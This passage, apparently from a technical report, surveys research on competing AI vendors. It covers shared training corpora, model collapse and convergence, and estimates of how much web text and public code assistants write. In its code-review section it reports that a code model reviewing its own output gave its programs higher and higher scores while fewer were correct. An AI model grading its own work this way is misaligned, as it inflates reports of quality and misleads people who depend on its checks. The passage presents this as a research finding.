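Some companies that offer AI tools license the models from others, as the design service Canva does. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyzes platforms that each pick one model from a common pool. Users go to the platform whose model serves them best and split evenly in a tie. A platform's payoff is the number of users it attracts, weighted by how well it serves them.

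In one example from the paper, half the users get a quality of 0.90 from model 1 and 0.85 from model 2. The other half get 0.35 from model 1 and 0.80 from model 2. Model 2 is better on average, but if both platforms use it, each earns 0.41. A platform that switches to model 1 wins all of the first half of the users and earns 0.45, so the platforms settle on different models. In a second example, model 2 is better for everyone, and both platforms adopt it.

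A larger choice of models doesn't always help users. When Wei and colleagues added a third model to the first example, it was strong enough overall that both platforms switched to it from the two specialized ones, and average quality for users fell from 0.85 to 0.84. In other cases, platforms keep switching models in response to each other and never reach a stable outcome.

Platforms also tend to choose the same model when one group of users is large enough. Wei and colleagues give a threshold for the size of this group that doesn't depend on the number of platforms, but under their assumptions that number matters. If ten platforms use the same model, each has a tenth of the users. One that switched to a model slightly better for a third of the users would win that entire third. With more platforms, it therefore becomes worthwhile to serve smaller groups.

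The number of distinct models affects the shared corpus more than the number of brands does. Two assistants that run on the same model make nearly the same errors, so adding the second does little to average them out.

### Leaderboards as a common target

Vendors also compete for rank in public comparisons. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers as dividing their investment among capabilities such as mathematics and coding. Each developer tries to maximize its average chance of winning a head-to-head comparison minus what it spends. Its production function describes how much capability it gets from a given investment.

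Developers with nearly the same production function end up with nearly the same mix of strengths, if the equilibrium is stable enough. Developers with different advantages can specialize. In one example, two developers each get four times as much from investing in their own specialty as in the other's, and each invests only in its own. But developers with different technologies can also end up with similar products. In another example, two developers invest in entirely different inputs and end up with almost identical mixes of strengths, because each uses its own most efficient way to build the capability that has the most weight on the leaderboard.

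Raman and colleagues then examined ratings of 422 models from 59 organizations on LM Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of model answers. The ratings run from March 2024 to September 2026, and the analysis uses eight categories. To compare relative strengths, they removed each developer's overall level and each category's average from the ratings.

They found no common mix of strengths. Developers were about as similar to one another as they would be if the scores were randomly reassigned, although some formed clusters. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and weaker in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's belonged to a different cluster. In 29 of the 104 developer-category pairs, performance stayed above or stayed below expectation in every quarter. Overall specialization rose at first and then fell.

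Performance levels did converge. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Developers improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every 10 points a developer trailed its best rival in a category, its next release gained about 4.8 more points there. Usage also spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many vendors' models, the effective number of developers, a count that gives little weight to those with little traffic, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026.

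Raman and colleagues acknowledge that these data can't show that leaderboards caused the convergence. The data also measure how well models do on different kinds of task, not how they write. Two assistants with different strengths could still both add too many comments. If voters everywhere like that habit, a leaderboard would encourage it in both.

### When vendors see only their own users

A vendor's private logs come from people who chose its assistant, and this selection can make competing assistants diverge. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), Dean, Curmei and colleagues study users who move toward services that work better for them while the services retrain on the users who remain. They show that every stable equilibrium is segmented, meaning that each group of users uses only one service.

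A vendor that specializes can get stuck with a model that works well only for its own users. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a user picks a habitual platform with probability τ, and otherwise picks the one with the lowest error for that user. Each learner trains only on the users it gets. The process settles because every learner's training lowers the total error across all users on the platforms they chose. But a learner can serve its own users perfectly while being arbitrarily bad for everyone else, even when a single model could serve the whole population well. It gets no data from the users it serves badly, so it can't learn to serve them better. The proof covers τ of one half or more, and the researchers saw the same problem in experiments with τ at 0.3.

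One solution is to learn from rivals. In the proposed method, a learner collects typical inputs from the whole population, gets answers to them from its rivals' models, and adds these to its training data. When the task was to predict from Alabama census records whether a person had a job, this raised one learner's accuracy from about 60% to about 78%. In a test of how many answers the method needs, 50 were enough to reach that accuracy.

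The method works if the learner can query a rival known to be generally good, if most rivals are good, or if it is known which rival specializes in which users. In the last case, no rival has to be good overall. The learner in these experiments queried its rivals only once, before training. Narang, Dean and colleagues warn that learners that repeatedly query each other could become unstable in a way that resembles model collapse.

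A shared corpus gives every vendor some of this benefit without deliberate questioning. It contains code from people who use other assistants or none, so a vendor can learn about tasks its own users rarely bring. But the corpus mixes everyone's output in proportion to its volume and doesn't direct each question to the rival best able to answer it. It also lacks the suggestions users rejected. Acceptance logs therefore lead vendors to specialize, while the corpus makes them more alike and spreads their errors as well as their strengths.

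### Who pays for a better corpus

Vendors that all draw on the corpus have a common-resource problem. One vendor can improve the corpus at its own expense, but its rivals share the benefit.

Narang and colleagues call the vendors' total loss the social cost. When vendor i changes its model, the slope of this cost contains Pᵢ, Qᵢ and the effect on rivals' losses. Plain retraining ignores both Qᵢ and the effect on rivals, while planning ignores only the effect on rivals. In the download example, ignoring that effect is useful, because vendors that counted each other's gains would steer the corpus as far as they could. Ignoring it does harm when the effect is a cleaner corpus.

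In the averaging model from the previous section, suppose the corpus has 20 units of human code and 80 units of assistant code, and four equal vendors each add two comment lines too many per 100 lines of code. The training data then drift to 8 comment lines per 100 above the human average. Suppose one vendor pays programmers for 5 more units of human code, which it can publish or keep private. The table gives the resulting drift.

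| What the paying vendor does | Drift of its own training data | Drift of its rivals' training data |
|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Keeps the new code private | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Publishes the new code | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Publishing is better even for the paying vendor's own data, because it improves rivals' models, whose cleaner output returns through the corpus. But the paying vendor receives only a quarter of the total benefit. If each line of drift costs every vendor $1 million, publishing is worth $1.6 million to the vendor that pays and $6.4 million to all four. If publishing costs $3 million, no vendor would pay for it alone, even though the four would gain as a group.

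Rivalry further weakens the incentive to publish code. A vendor that cares only about its lead over the others gains nothing by publishing, since everyone's data improve equally, but gains a small lead by keeping the code private. Hudson's zero-sum scores would have the same drawback here, because removing the reward for making the corpus more predictable also removes any reward for making it better.

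Keeping assistant output out of the corpus raises the same difficulty. If one of the four vendors marked its output so that everyone could exclude it from training, the drift would fall from 8 lines to 6 for all of them. That vendor would have to do the marking and would lose any users who dislike it, and the assistant code left in the corpus would reflect only its rivals' habits. A dominant vendor has more reason to mark its output. If it wrote 70% of the assistant code, excluding its output would cut the drift to 2.4 lines, and most of the users who benefited would be its own.

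## Experiments with language models that retrain on a common pool

Few experiments have let several language models retrain on each other's output. Each round requires retraining every model, so researchers use small models and usually stop after ten to fifteen rounds.

These experiments grew out of work on single models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues found that models trained repeatedly on their own output lost rare content and got worse, a process known as model collapse. Xie and Hu describe three errors that build up from round to round: a finite sample misses rare items, the model can't represent every pattern in the data, and training stops short of the best fit. A language model retrained without any human data can end up giving the same output every time.

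Later researchers found that accumulating data, which also damps cycles, limits the damage. Suppose a model only estimates an average, and each round generates as many samples as the original dataset had. If the vendor discards the old data every time, each round adds a sampling error as large as the first one, so the tenth model's estimate has ten times the variance of the first. If the vendor keeps everything, the error added in round t is 1/t as large. The variance is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times its original value, a sum that never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Vu and colleagues cite recent work that extends this limit to models in general.

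### Public, private and generated data

In Vu and colleagues' model of several vendors, each training set combines public human data available to every vendor, private human data belonging to one vendor, and data generated by all the vendors' current models. The generated share of the training data is α, which plays the same role as the fraction a in the averaging model. The private share of the human data is β. If both are 0.5, a training set is half generated, a quarter private and a quarter public. Vendors reuse the same human data in every round, so all new data are generated.

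For the mathematics, Vu and colleagues replace the language models with linear regressions. Each model is a list of coefficients that predicts a number from several features, and each vendor fits its coefficients by least squares. If θ lists all the vendors' coefficients, one round of retraining gives

next θ = P × (estimates from the human data) + Q × (current θ) + noise

The matrices P and Q depend on α, on β and on which features appear in each dataset. If the spectral radius of Q is below 1, the average coefficients converge and their variance settles at a finite level. This holds for every α below 1 if the private data have some weight and the generated data cover the features in the same proportions as the private data. When α is 1, the variance grows by a fixed amount every round, as it does for a single model that discards its old data.

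The model also shows how a vendor can benefit from a rival's private data without seeing them. A vendor starts with a biased model if its own data leave some coefficients undetermined. Its rivals' output carries information about those coefficients, and under the right conditions every vendor's bias disappears.

In an invented example, two vendors each have an assistant with one number to learn for science and one for arithmetic, and the correct value of both is 1. Vendor 1's private data cover only science and vendor 2's only arithmetic, so each assistant starts with a value of 0 for the other subject. All the human data are private, α is 0.5, and both assistants answer the same number of questions on each subject. After one round, vendor 1's arithmetic value is 0.5, the average of a right answer and a wrong one. It rises to 0.63 and 0.72 in the next two rounds and reaches 0.96 after ten.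 Vendor 1's science value drops from 1 to 0.75 in the first round, because its assistant trains on vendor 2's wrong answers, and then recovers.

With α at 1, both assistants would have a value of 0.5 for both subjects after the first round, so they would agree completely but be half wrong. Their values would then stay there, apart from random noise.

In this kind of model, assistants add only random noise that averages out to zero to what they have learned, and all the human data reflect the same true coefficients. Retraining therefore has no shared bias to magnify, which makes this model more optimistic than the averaging model. The result that every vendor approaches the truth depends on the assumption that no such bias exists.

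Too much generated data is still harmful. In a calculation with four vendors, Vu and colleagues compared each vendor's error with that of an ideal model fitted to everyone's human data. Small to moderate values of α brought all the vendors closer to the ideal than training on human data alone did. The gains were larger when private data had more weight, because the vendors then had more to learn from each other.

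### Three small models with different subjects

Vu and colleagues tested these predictions on three copies of OPT-350m, a 350-million-parameter language model from Meta. The first copy had a private dataset of physics, chemistry and biology questions, the second had one of grade-school arithmetic problems, and the third had one of grade-school science questions. The public data was a collection of books.

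The experiment ran for 15 rounds. In each round, every model answered questions from its own private dataset, and the researchers pooled the answers. They then trained each model for 100 steps on 12,500 examples, mixed in the proportions set by α and β. They tried 0, 0.5 and 1 for both α and β and measured each model's loss on all three subjects.

When α was 0, the models never trained on each other's output, and each did worse on a rival's subject than the rival that specialized in it. In one case, a model's loss on a rival's subject was about 3, compared with about 2 for the rival.

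With α at 0.5, the first model's loss on that subject fell to about 2, matching the specialist. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely words or word pieces the model is choosing among. A fall in loss from 3 to 2 reduces perplexity from about 20 to about 7. The models' losses became similar on every subject, whatever the value of β. The two science models also improved each other when the mix included private data.

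When α was 1, the models retrained only on generated text. The theory predicts that error rises as α approaches 1, and Vu and colleagues report that the language models followed this pattern.

The experiment shows that the models came to perform similarly, but not that they came to share a style or a set of errors. Models with equal losses can still produce different text. For example, two models can be equally good at arithmetic and make different mistakes.

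The pool was also unusually helpful because each model wrote only about its specialty. If the two vendors in the invented example did the same, vendor 1 would learn the correct arithmetic value in one round instead of approaching it over ten. People ask real assistants about all kinds of subjects, so a public corpus mixes the specialist's answers with those of weaker models.

### One model or sixteen

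Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared one model trained on all the data with groups of models that each trained on part of it. They divided 0.8 million tokens (words or word pieces) of Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of the same small model. After training, each copy generated a continuation of each passage in its own part of the original text. The researchers shuffled all the continuations and divided them equally among the copies as training data for the next round.

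The experiment was run separately with OPT-125m and GPT-2, which each have about 125 million parameters. Perplexity was measured after every round on Wikipedia text held out of training.

The number of models that gave the lowest average perplexity depended on how many rounds the average covered. The single model did best over the first three rounds with OPT-125m and the first two with GPT-2, but then deteriorated quickly. Over all ten rounds, four models did best in both families. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had so little data, but it improved over later rounds. When Hodel and West extended the OPT-125m experiment to twenty rounds, the best number of models kept rising.

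Three changes made the experiment somewhat more realistic:

- Models with about 350 million parameters collapsed faster when they were alone or in pairs, but did better in large groups. The best number over ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. More data had a smaller and less consistent effect.
- Replacing 10% of the generated text with original Wikipedia text in each round lowered perplexity, most of all for the single model. The best number of models still rose with the number of rounds in much the same way.
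- The main experiment always used the most probable continuation that a search could find, a method that made errors grow faster in Taori and Hashimoto's work. Random sampling at a moderate temperature, which makes less probable words more common, helped the single model slightly and the larger groups not at all. A high temperature harmed the larger groups.

The benefit of having several models therefore doesn't depend on a particular model family or way of generating text. The test with 10% human text is still far from the situation of a vendor that keeps its old corpus and may train mostly on human text.

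### Diversity or less training

Dividing a fixed dataset among more models also reduces how much each one trains. With sixteen models, each has a sixteenth of the data and, because every model goes through its data five times per round, takes a sixteenth as many training steps as a single model trained on the whole dataset. In ten rounds, it takes fewer steps than the single model takes in one. Each of the sixteen might therefore deteriorate less simply because it changes less.

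Hodel and West tested whether less training explains the whole benefit. They retrained a single model on smaller amounts of its own output, which also reduced the number of training steps. Its perplexity was similar, which is evidence against that explanation. Having more models is also not enough by itself, because two identical models that each trained on the full dataset still collapsed.

Another check kept the amount of data per model fixed. Two models that started from different halves of the Wikipedia text did better in every round than two that both started from the same half. However, the first pair had twice as much distinct human text between them, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from using different models and how much from having more information.

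The comparison most relevant to competing vendors paired OPT-125m with GPT-2. All the models trained on the same Wikipedia text, but the mixed pair did better than two copies of either model. Real vendors are in a similar position when they train different models on a shared corpus. The two models had also learned from different text before the experiment, so each could still pass on something the other lacked.

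Overfitting is harder to rule out. When Hodel and West repeatedly retrained OPT-125m on the same real text, it got worse by about as much as when it trained on its own output. Self-training harmed GPT-2 more than the real text did. Hodel and West conclude that overfitting contributes to the decline but doesn't fully explain it. For OPT-125m at least, part of the apparent collapse may come from training too many times on similar text, whether people or a model wrote it.

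To test whether the larger group wrote better text, Hodel and West trained one fresh copy of OPT-125m on the output of the sixteen models and another on the output of the single model. The two copies did about equally well. Apparently the pooled text was no better in itself, but it was more useful to models that hadn't written it.

They describe this usefulness with a quantity called effective data quality:

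(distance of the training data from the truth) − (distance of the model from the truth)

A negative value means the data are closer to the truth than the model, so training on them should help. A model's own output is about as far from the truth as the model, so the model gains little from training on it. A rival's output may be right where the model is wrong. Hodel and West introduced this measure to explain their results rather than predict them, and it leaves out the direction of each error. Two models equally far from the truth may still correct each other if their errors differ in direction.

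### A common store of text without retraining

Assistants that search the web can influence each other before anyone retrains them. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The models shared a store that initially held 20 posts about cryptocurrencies, balanced among positive, neutral and negative views. At each of 60 steps, every model read a random half of the store, answered the same question about the future of Bitcoin 40 times, and added one answer to the store. By the end, about 90% of the posts were machine-written.

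The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, averaged the lists for each model, and combined the distances between the three averages into one figure, which fell from about 20 to about 5. At first, one model wrote about a stable price and another about adoption by large companies. By step 60, all three mentioned mainstream adoption, institutions, a growing user base, regulation, volatility and security in almost the same words. Each model's 40 answers had also become nearly identical to one another.

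Part of this convergence may be due to larger samples. The number of posts that each model read grew from 10 to about 100, and two large random samples from one store resemble each other more than two small ones do. A comparison with a growing store of human posts would show how much of the effect came from machine-written text. The experiment also covers only one question on one topic, and the models' parameters never changed.

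To explain the result, Wang and colleagues analyze a simpler system of Gaussian mixtures. Each model is a weighted sum of the same fixed bell curves, which can stand for different opinions, and only the weights change. In each round, a model draws k points from the common store and moves its weights towards the average of everything in the store. That average is the same for all models, so it cancels when one model's weights are subtracted from another's. On average, the remaining difference is multiplied by

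(1 − 1/k)^k

This is about 0.37 when k is large, so the expected difference soon becomes negligible.

The proof is only a sketch. It assumes that the bell curves barely overlap and that the store starts empty. Its conclusion that the differences vanish relies on their average vanishing, which could also happen if positive and negative differences cancel. In practice, random variation should shrink as the models draw more points, and the differences did approach zero in five simulations with two bell curves. The argument shows that the models converge, but not whether they end up near the original balance of opinions.

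### How much difference survives

Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, calculate how much of the difference between models remains once they settle. Their models form a network in which each one trains on its own human data and on the output of the models linked to it. They measure diversity as the variance of the models' average outputs. If the links are symmetric and each model reproduces its training data on average, then

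output diversity ≤ human-data diversity / (1 + λμ)²

Here λ is the amount of generated data per unit of human data, and μ measures how well the network is connected. When two groups of vendors have few links between them, μ is low, so the groups can remain different.

When all vendors draw equally on one pool, μ is 1 and the two sides are equal. In the notation of the averaging model, the difference between any two vendors' outputs is then (1 − a) times the difference between their human data. If two vendors' human data differ by 10 comment lines per 100 lines of code, their assistants' outputs differ by 5 lines when half the training data are pooled and by 2 lines when 80% are. Differences in the assistants' own errors would add to this difference.

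This formula applies when each vendor has human data on the feature. If a vendor has none, as with arithmetic for vendor 1 in the earlier example, its model learns the feature only from the pool, and the difference disappears entirely. That may be why the losses in Vu and colleagues' experiment became nearly equal even though half the training data were still human.

Wei and colleagues tested their predictions on four image generators that each had pictures of different objects. The models became more alike when more of the training data were generated and when the network had more links. The exception was models that trained only on their own output, which stayed different because they had become unstable. Variety among assistants therefore doesn't always mean they have preserved something useful.

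### Adding user selection

None of the language-model experiments described so far includes users who choose between outputs. Zhang and colleagues added simulated users to two image generators. The first model's users liked warm colors, and the second's liked cool ones. Half of each training set was real images, and the rest was generated images that simulated users had selected.

The researchers then gave the first model 2,000 more selected images per round. This made its users more satisfied when at most 30% of its generated data came from the rival, but less satisfied when the share was larger. When both models depended heavily on each other, neither satisfied its users, and more selection hardly helped.

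Zhang and colleagues also tested two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. One copy summarized long articles and the other paraphrased short texts. To study an extreme case, they trained each copy only on material from the other's task. By their own users' standards, both copies improved on the other task's texts but barely changed on texts from their own task.

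Knowledge from a rival's data may therefore not transfer to the tasks a vendor's users want done. Transfer looked more successful in Vu and colleagues' experiment because the tests directly covered the rival's subjects.

Both experiments used fixed scoring rules for selection. A programmer who accepts a suggestion, by contrast, may be in a hurry, may edit it later, and may like it because it resembles code from another assistant. No experiment with several language models has yet reproduced this kind of selection.

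### Code and its reviewers

So far, experiments on code seem to have followed one model at a time. *Chasing Shadows*, a 2025 study of common mistakes in research on language models and security, retrained a code model for ten generations, each on the output of the one before. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, added a review step to such a loop. They worked mainly with SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters, and checked their results on three other model families.

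In each round, the model wrote programs and then trained on 5,000 of them. The researchers compared three policies: no review, fixed checks such as whether the code compiled, and review by the model itself. Under every policy, the models ended up worse at programming tasks than at the start. The fixed checks kept the code executable and sometimes slowed the decline, but they couldn't stop it because a program can compile and still do the wrong thing.

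Self-review sometimes worked well at first but later lost its effect. In the clearest case, the model gave its own programs higher and higher scores while fewer of them were correct. Song and colleagues explain this with a simple rule for what enters the next training set:

share of a program after review ∝ (probability that the model writes it) × (probability that the reviewer accepts it)

If the reviewer accepts everything the model tends to write at the same rate, the second factor is constant and the review changes nothing. In the averaging model, this corresponds to c, the fraction of the deviation that checks remove, falling towards zero.

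One company's assistant may review code that a competitor's assistant wrote. The review should catch errors that the reviewer wouldn't make itself, but miss errors that both assistants make. An experiment could test this by having two code models review each other's output before both retrain on it.

### Comparing the results

The table compares the experiments in which several models drew on each other's output without user selection.

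| Experiment | Human data after the start | Quality | Differences between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues, three language models, α = 0.5 | Half of each training set | Loss on a rival's subject fell from about 3 to about 2 | Losses on each subject became similar |
| Hodel and West, up to sixteen language models | None, or 10% | Four models did best over ten rounds in the main experiment | Perplexities across passages and models became less spread out |
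| Wang and colleagues, three language models without retraining | The 20 original posts, about 10% of the store by the end | Not measured | Distance between average answers fell from about 20 to about 5 |
| Wei and colleagues, four image generators | Varied | Images got worse as the generated share rose | Differences shrank with more generated data and more links |

The same process lets pooling spread knowledge, slow collapse and make models more alike. A model gains from a rival's output when that output contains information that the model lacks, but learning it makes the two models more similar and so reduces the differences that produce the gains. In Hodel and West's main experiment, nothing replaced those differences after the data was first divided, because every later training set was a random sample from the same pool. The advantage of larger groups still lasted for twenty rounds.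 Real vendors can create new differences with private data and new training methods.

These experiments provide much less evidence about shared biases. Each group in Hodel and West's main experiment consisted of copies of one model, so they started with the same errors, and exchanging text could not reveal errors they all made. Average loss, like a vendor's usual accuracy check, could also miss a small tendency that all the models share.

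### Size, market share and motives

When several language models shared a pool, each had at most 350 million parameters, except for the two half-billion-parameter models in Zhang and colleagues' test. Hodel and West estimate that leading assistants have trillions of parameters. In their experiments, larger models collapsed more severely in isolation and benefited more from diversity, but the experiments covered only two sizes, less than a factor of three apart. Better models also write better training data. A small model's continuation of a Wikipedia article is usually worse than the original, but code that a current assistant has written and tested may be better than much of the human code in the corpus.

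The vendors in these experiments contributed equally to the pool. With unequal shares, errors average out less, and knowledge could also spread more slowly. In the earlier example with science and arithmetic, each vendor supplied half the pool, and vendor 1's error in arithmetic shrank by 25% a round. If vendor 2, the arithmetic specialist, supplied only 10%, the error would shrink by 5% a round. It would take about 45 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size, instead of 8, because vendor 1 would be retraining mostly on its own wrong answers.

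None of the simulated vendors tried to make money. The researchers chose how much generated data each model used, and everything the models were prompted to write was published. A real vendor can buy human data, filter out a rival's text, or keep its best output private. It can also release a model early because a competitor has done so, which changes the timing of the retraining loop as well as the data in it.

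## How much of the shared corpus assistants write, and what vendors do with it

How far a shared bias can drift depends on the fraction of each training set that assistants wrote. Outsiders can't see the training sets, but they can examine the web pages and code that vendors collect. Published estimates of the assistant-written share of this material range from under 1% to almost 90%, mainly because researchers count different things, such as whole pages, new articles, or code changes that carry an agent's signature.

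### Web pages, encyclopedia articles and papers

The broadest survey, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), covers 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl archives dated January 2019 to August 2026. It estimates that AI wrote or edited text on about 24% of the pages in the latest crawl. It counts only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of what Common Crawl captures. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

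The share of AI text varies widely across the web. AI text appeared on 33% of English-only pages but 17% of pages without English, and on 29.5% of .com pages but about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. It was also rarer on sites that many important sites link to, with a share of 27.5% in the least-linked group and 11.6% in the most-linked group, a few hundred sites such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. A vendor that favors widely linked sites would therefore collect a smaller share of assistant text than a random crawl would.

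Detectors make many mistakes on this material. Open Pangram, the main detector in the survey, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, when the web held hardly any AI text. On labeled test sets, it caught about 72% of fully AI-generated English text but only 36% of the non-English text. Visokay and colleagues correct for both kinds of error, using the old crawls to estimate false alarms and the labeled text to estimate misses. The correction for misses is weaker because nobody has labeled a sample of real web pages from 2026. If the detector misses more on those pages than it did in the tests, the true share is above 24%. A second detector, Binoculars, did barely better than chance on web pages.

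Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* used the same detector and the same archive but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English pages from July 2026. Pew included short pages and did not correct for missed text. Allowing for both could raise its figure to about 22%, still well below 33%. The rest of the gap probably comes from how each team ran the detector. Pew analyzed all the text on a page, including menus, and reports that its setup flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, so that setup was probably stricter.

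Both surveys count old pages along with new ones. Pew found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also reports about 35% for English-language websites that first appeared around mid-2025. The highest figure comes from the marketing firm Graphite, whose *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* examined 55,400 English articles and found that AI had mainly written about half of those published in early 2026.

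Graphite averaged three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT. They missed 2% or less of the articles that Graphite had three current models write from summaries. Those test articles were unedited, so the detectors probably miss more in practice. Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share has stayed near one half since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues' estimate kept rising. The two trends are compatible because new pages keep replacing old ones and articles are only one kind of page.

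Evidence on encyclopedias and question-and-answer sites is thinner. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) cites an estimate from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) that over 5% of new Wikipedia articles contain passages that AI probably wrote. The 2024 paper set its detectors to flag 1% of older articles by mistake. Its estimate is now two years old and covers only new articles, which are a small part of the encyclopedia. Stack Overflow, the main site for programming questions, bans AI-generated answers, which gives users a reason to disguise them. Its moderators removed suspected ones with the help of the detector described in *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), but there is no good current estimate of how many remain.

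The highest shares are for scientific papers. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that a model helped with 54% of astronomy papers in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026, give or take eight to ten percentage points. It compares how often papers use words common in model-written text with how often those words appear in papers whose authors declared using a model. Nearly all of those authors declared help with grammar, clarity or editing, so the estimate counts papers in which a model played some part, and in many of them it may have written very little of the text.

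### Public code

Programmers save changes to a repository as commits. They often propose a group of commits as a pull request, which someone then merges or closes. Many coding agents sign their commits or pull requests. Most of the recent estimates of the share of code that assistants write are based on counting these marks.

RedMonk, an analyst firm, found marks disclosing AI use on less than 1% of commits to 15 large infrastructure projects in the first half of 2026. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched 5,682 repositories behind widely used software packages and found such marks on 4.1% of commits over the same six months. The paper searched for more kinds of mark than RedMonk did, but the choice of projects explains most of the difference. Counting only the kinds RedMonk searched for, the shares were 0.5% for RedMonk's projects and 3.6% for the larger set.

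Estimates for GitHub as a whole are similar or higher. Conffab's *Damn Claude, that's a lot of commits* estimates that AI tools made about 5% of public commits in March 2026. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched over 180 million repositories on GitHub and other sites and reports 6.7% for the same month, but only within projects that had at least one AI commit. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) found signs of an agent in 17.8% of a small sample of pull requests from late November. GitHub's own figures, reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), show that 17% of pull requests began with an agent's draft in March and over 40% did in September.

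| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk | Commits to 15 infrastructure projects, first half of 2026 | Under 1% |
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | Commits to repositories behind widely used packages, July 2026 | 5.3% |
| Conffab | Public GitHub commits, March 2026 | About 5% |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits in projects with at least one AI commit, March 2026 | 6.7% |
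| Amplifying | The 1,990 latest public pull requests, late November 2026 | 17.8% |
| EconoTimes, from GitHub | Pull requests that began with an agent's draft, September 2026 | Over 40% |

Amplifying's sample figure may be too low because its weekly counts for GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Jules fell by about 99% or more within four weeks, which looks like a tracking fault. For October, Amplifying gives a marked share of 30.1% across 32 programming languages. If GitHub's figure includes private repositories, it counts some code that never reaches the shared corpus.

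Counting the marks that assistants leave in code gives only a minimum for how much they wrote. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand and found few false alarms for most kinds of mark, but any single detection method misses many commits. They combined several methods and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, of which a search for Claude's own account would have found 3.3%. Merging a pull request as a single commit can erase an agent's signature, and ordinary code completions usually leave no mark.

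*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) avoids this problem by classifying the code itself. It estimates that by December 2024 AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that US developers contributed to projects on GitHub. Signed commits were still rare then, and as late as August 2025 they made up only 0.5% of commits in the critical packages. However, a classifier may mistake a person's code for AI-written code if that person has picked up an assistant's habits.

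In a small sample, Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. If that ratio held generally, agents that made 5.3% of commits would have written about 9% of the added lines.

### Several vendors in the same repositories

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 pull requests made by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) in 116,211 repositories. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) examines the 2,807 of these repositories that had more than 100 stars, a measure of popularity, and reports that 8.3% received pull requests from two or more of the agents between December 2024 and July 2025.

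The true overlap is probably larger. Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits in 7,102 repositories over the same period, and 79% of those repositories are missing from AIDev's pull requests. Codex, by contrast, has 814,522 pull requests but hardly any signed commits. By July 2026, 353 repositories in the survey of critical packages contained instruction files for coding agents. Of these, 240 had AGENTS.md, which Codex and other agents read, and 204 had CLAUDE.md, which is for Claude. At least 91 must therefore have had both, although such files show only that someone prepared for an agent.

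Agents can influence each other through training even when they work in different repositories, because a crawler collects all of those repositories. Sharing a repository matters more for the acceptance logs.

The vendors' contributions are very unequal. In the critical packages, about 64% of the declared marks named Claude or Claude Code, 28% Copilot and 4% Cursor. With those shares, errors specific to each vendor would cancel about as well as they would with two equal vendors. Amplifying attributes 83% of all signed output to Claude Code, which would reduce the equivalent number of equal vendors to about 1.4. Both sources probably overstate Claude's lead, because Claude Code signs its work by default, while most code from Cursor's editor and Codex's command-line tool appears under the developer's name. Copilot's mark also doesn't show which model wrote the code, because users can choose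 among several vendors' models.

### What vendors disclose

The training summaries for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 list web material from as late as May and July 2026. Visokay and colleagues estimate that more than a fifth of the pages in an unfiltered crawl from those months contained AI text. Because the summaries don't show how much of that text remains after filtering, outsiders can't calculate what fraction of either model's training data assistants wrote.

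Researchers can instead test whether newer crawls make worse training data. In 2024, the FineWeb team, which produced a filtered version of Common Crawl, trained small models on individual crawls. Phrases typical of ChatGPT had become more common in the latest crawls, but models trained on those crawls did no worse on benchmarks. This is reassuring about the period before mid-2024 but is weak evidence about 2026, because in early 2024 AI text was on only 7% of .com pages, less than a quarter of the present share. Benchmarks would also miss a harmless habit or a slight preference for one software library.

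### Controls a vendor can apply alone

The simplest control is to keep dated archives. Common Crawl publishes its past crawls, so any vendor can train partly on text from before 2022, which is almost free of assistant output. But that text contains nothing about later libraries or language versions.

A vendor can also filter recent text with a detector. In a rough calculation from Visokay and colleagues' figures, 328 of 1,000 English-only pages contain AI text. A detector that catches 72% of those pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the others would remove about 236 AI pages and 30 human ones, lowering the AI share from 33% to about 13%. If shares of pages are used in place of shares of text, this lowers the averaging model's multiplier for the training data from about 0.5 to 0.14. The detector would discard a larger share of the human writing on bilingual pages, over a quarter, and would miss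 most of the AI text in other languages.

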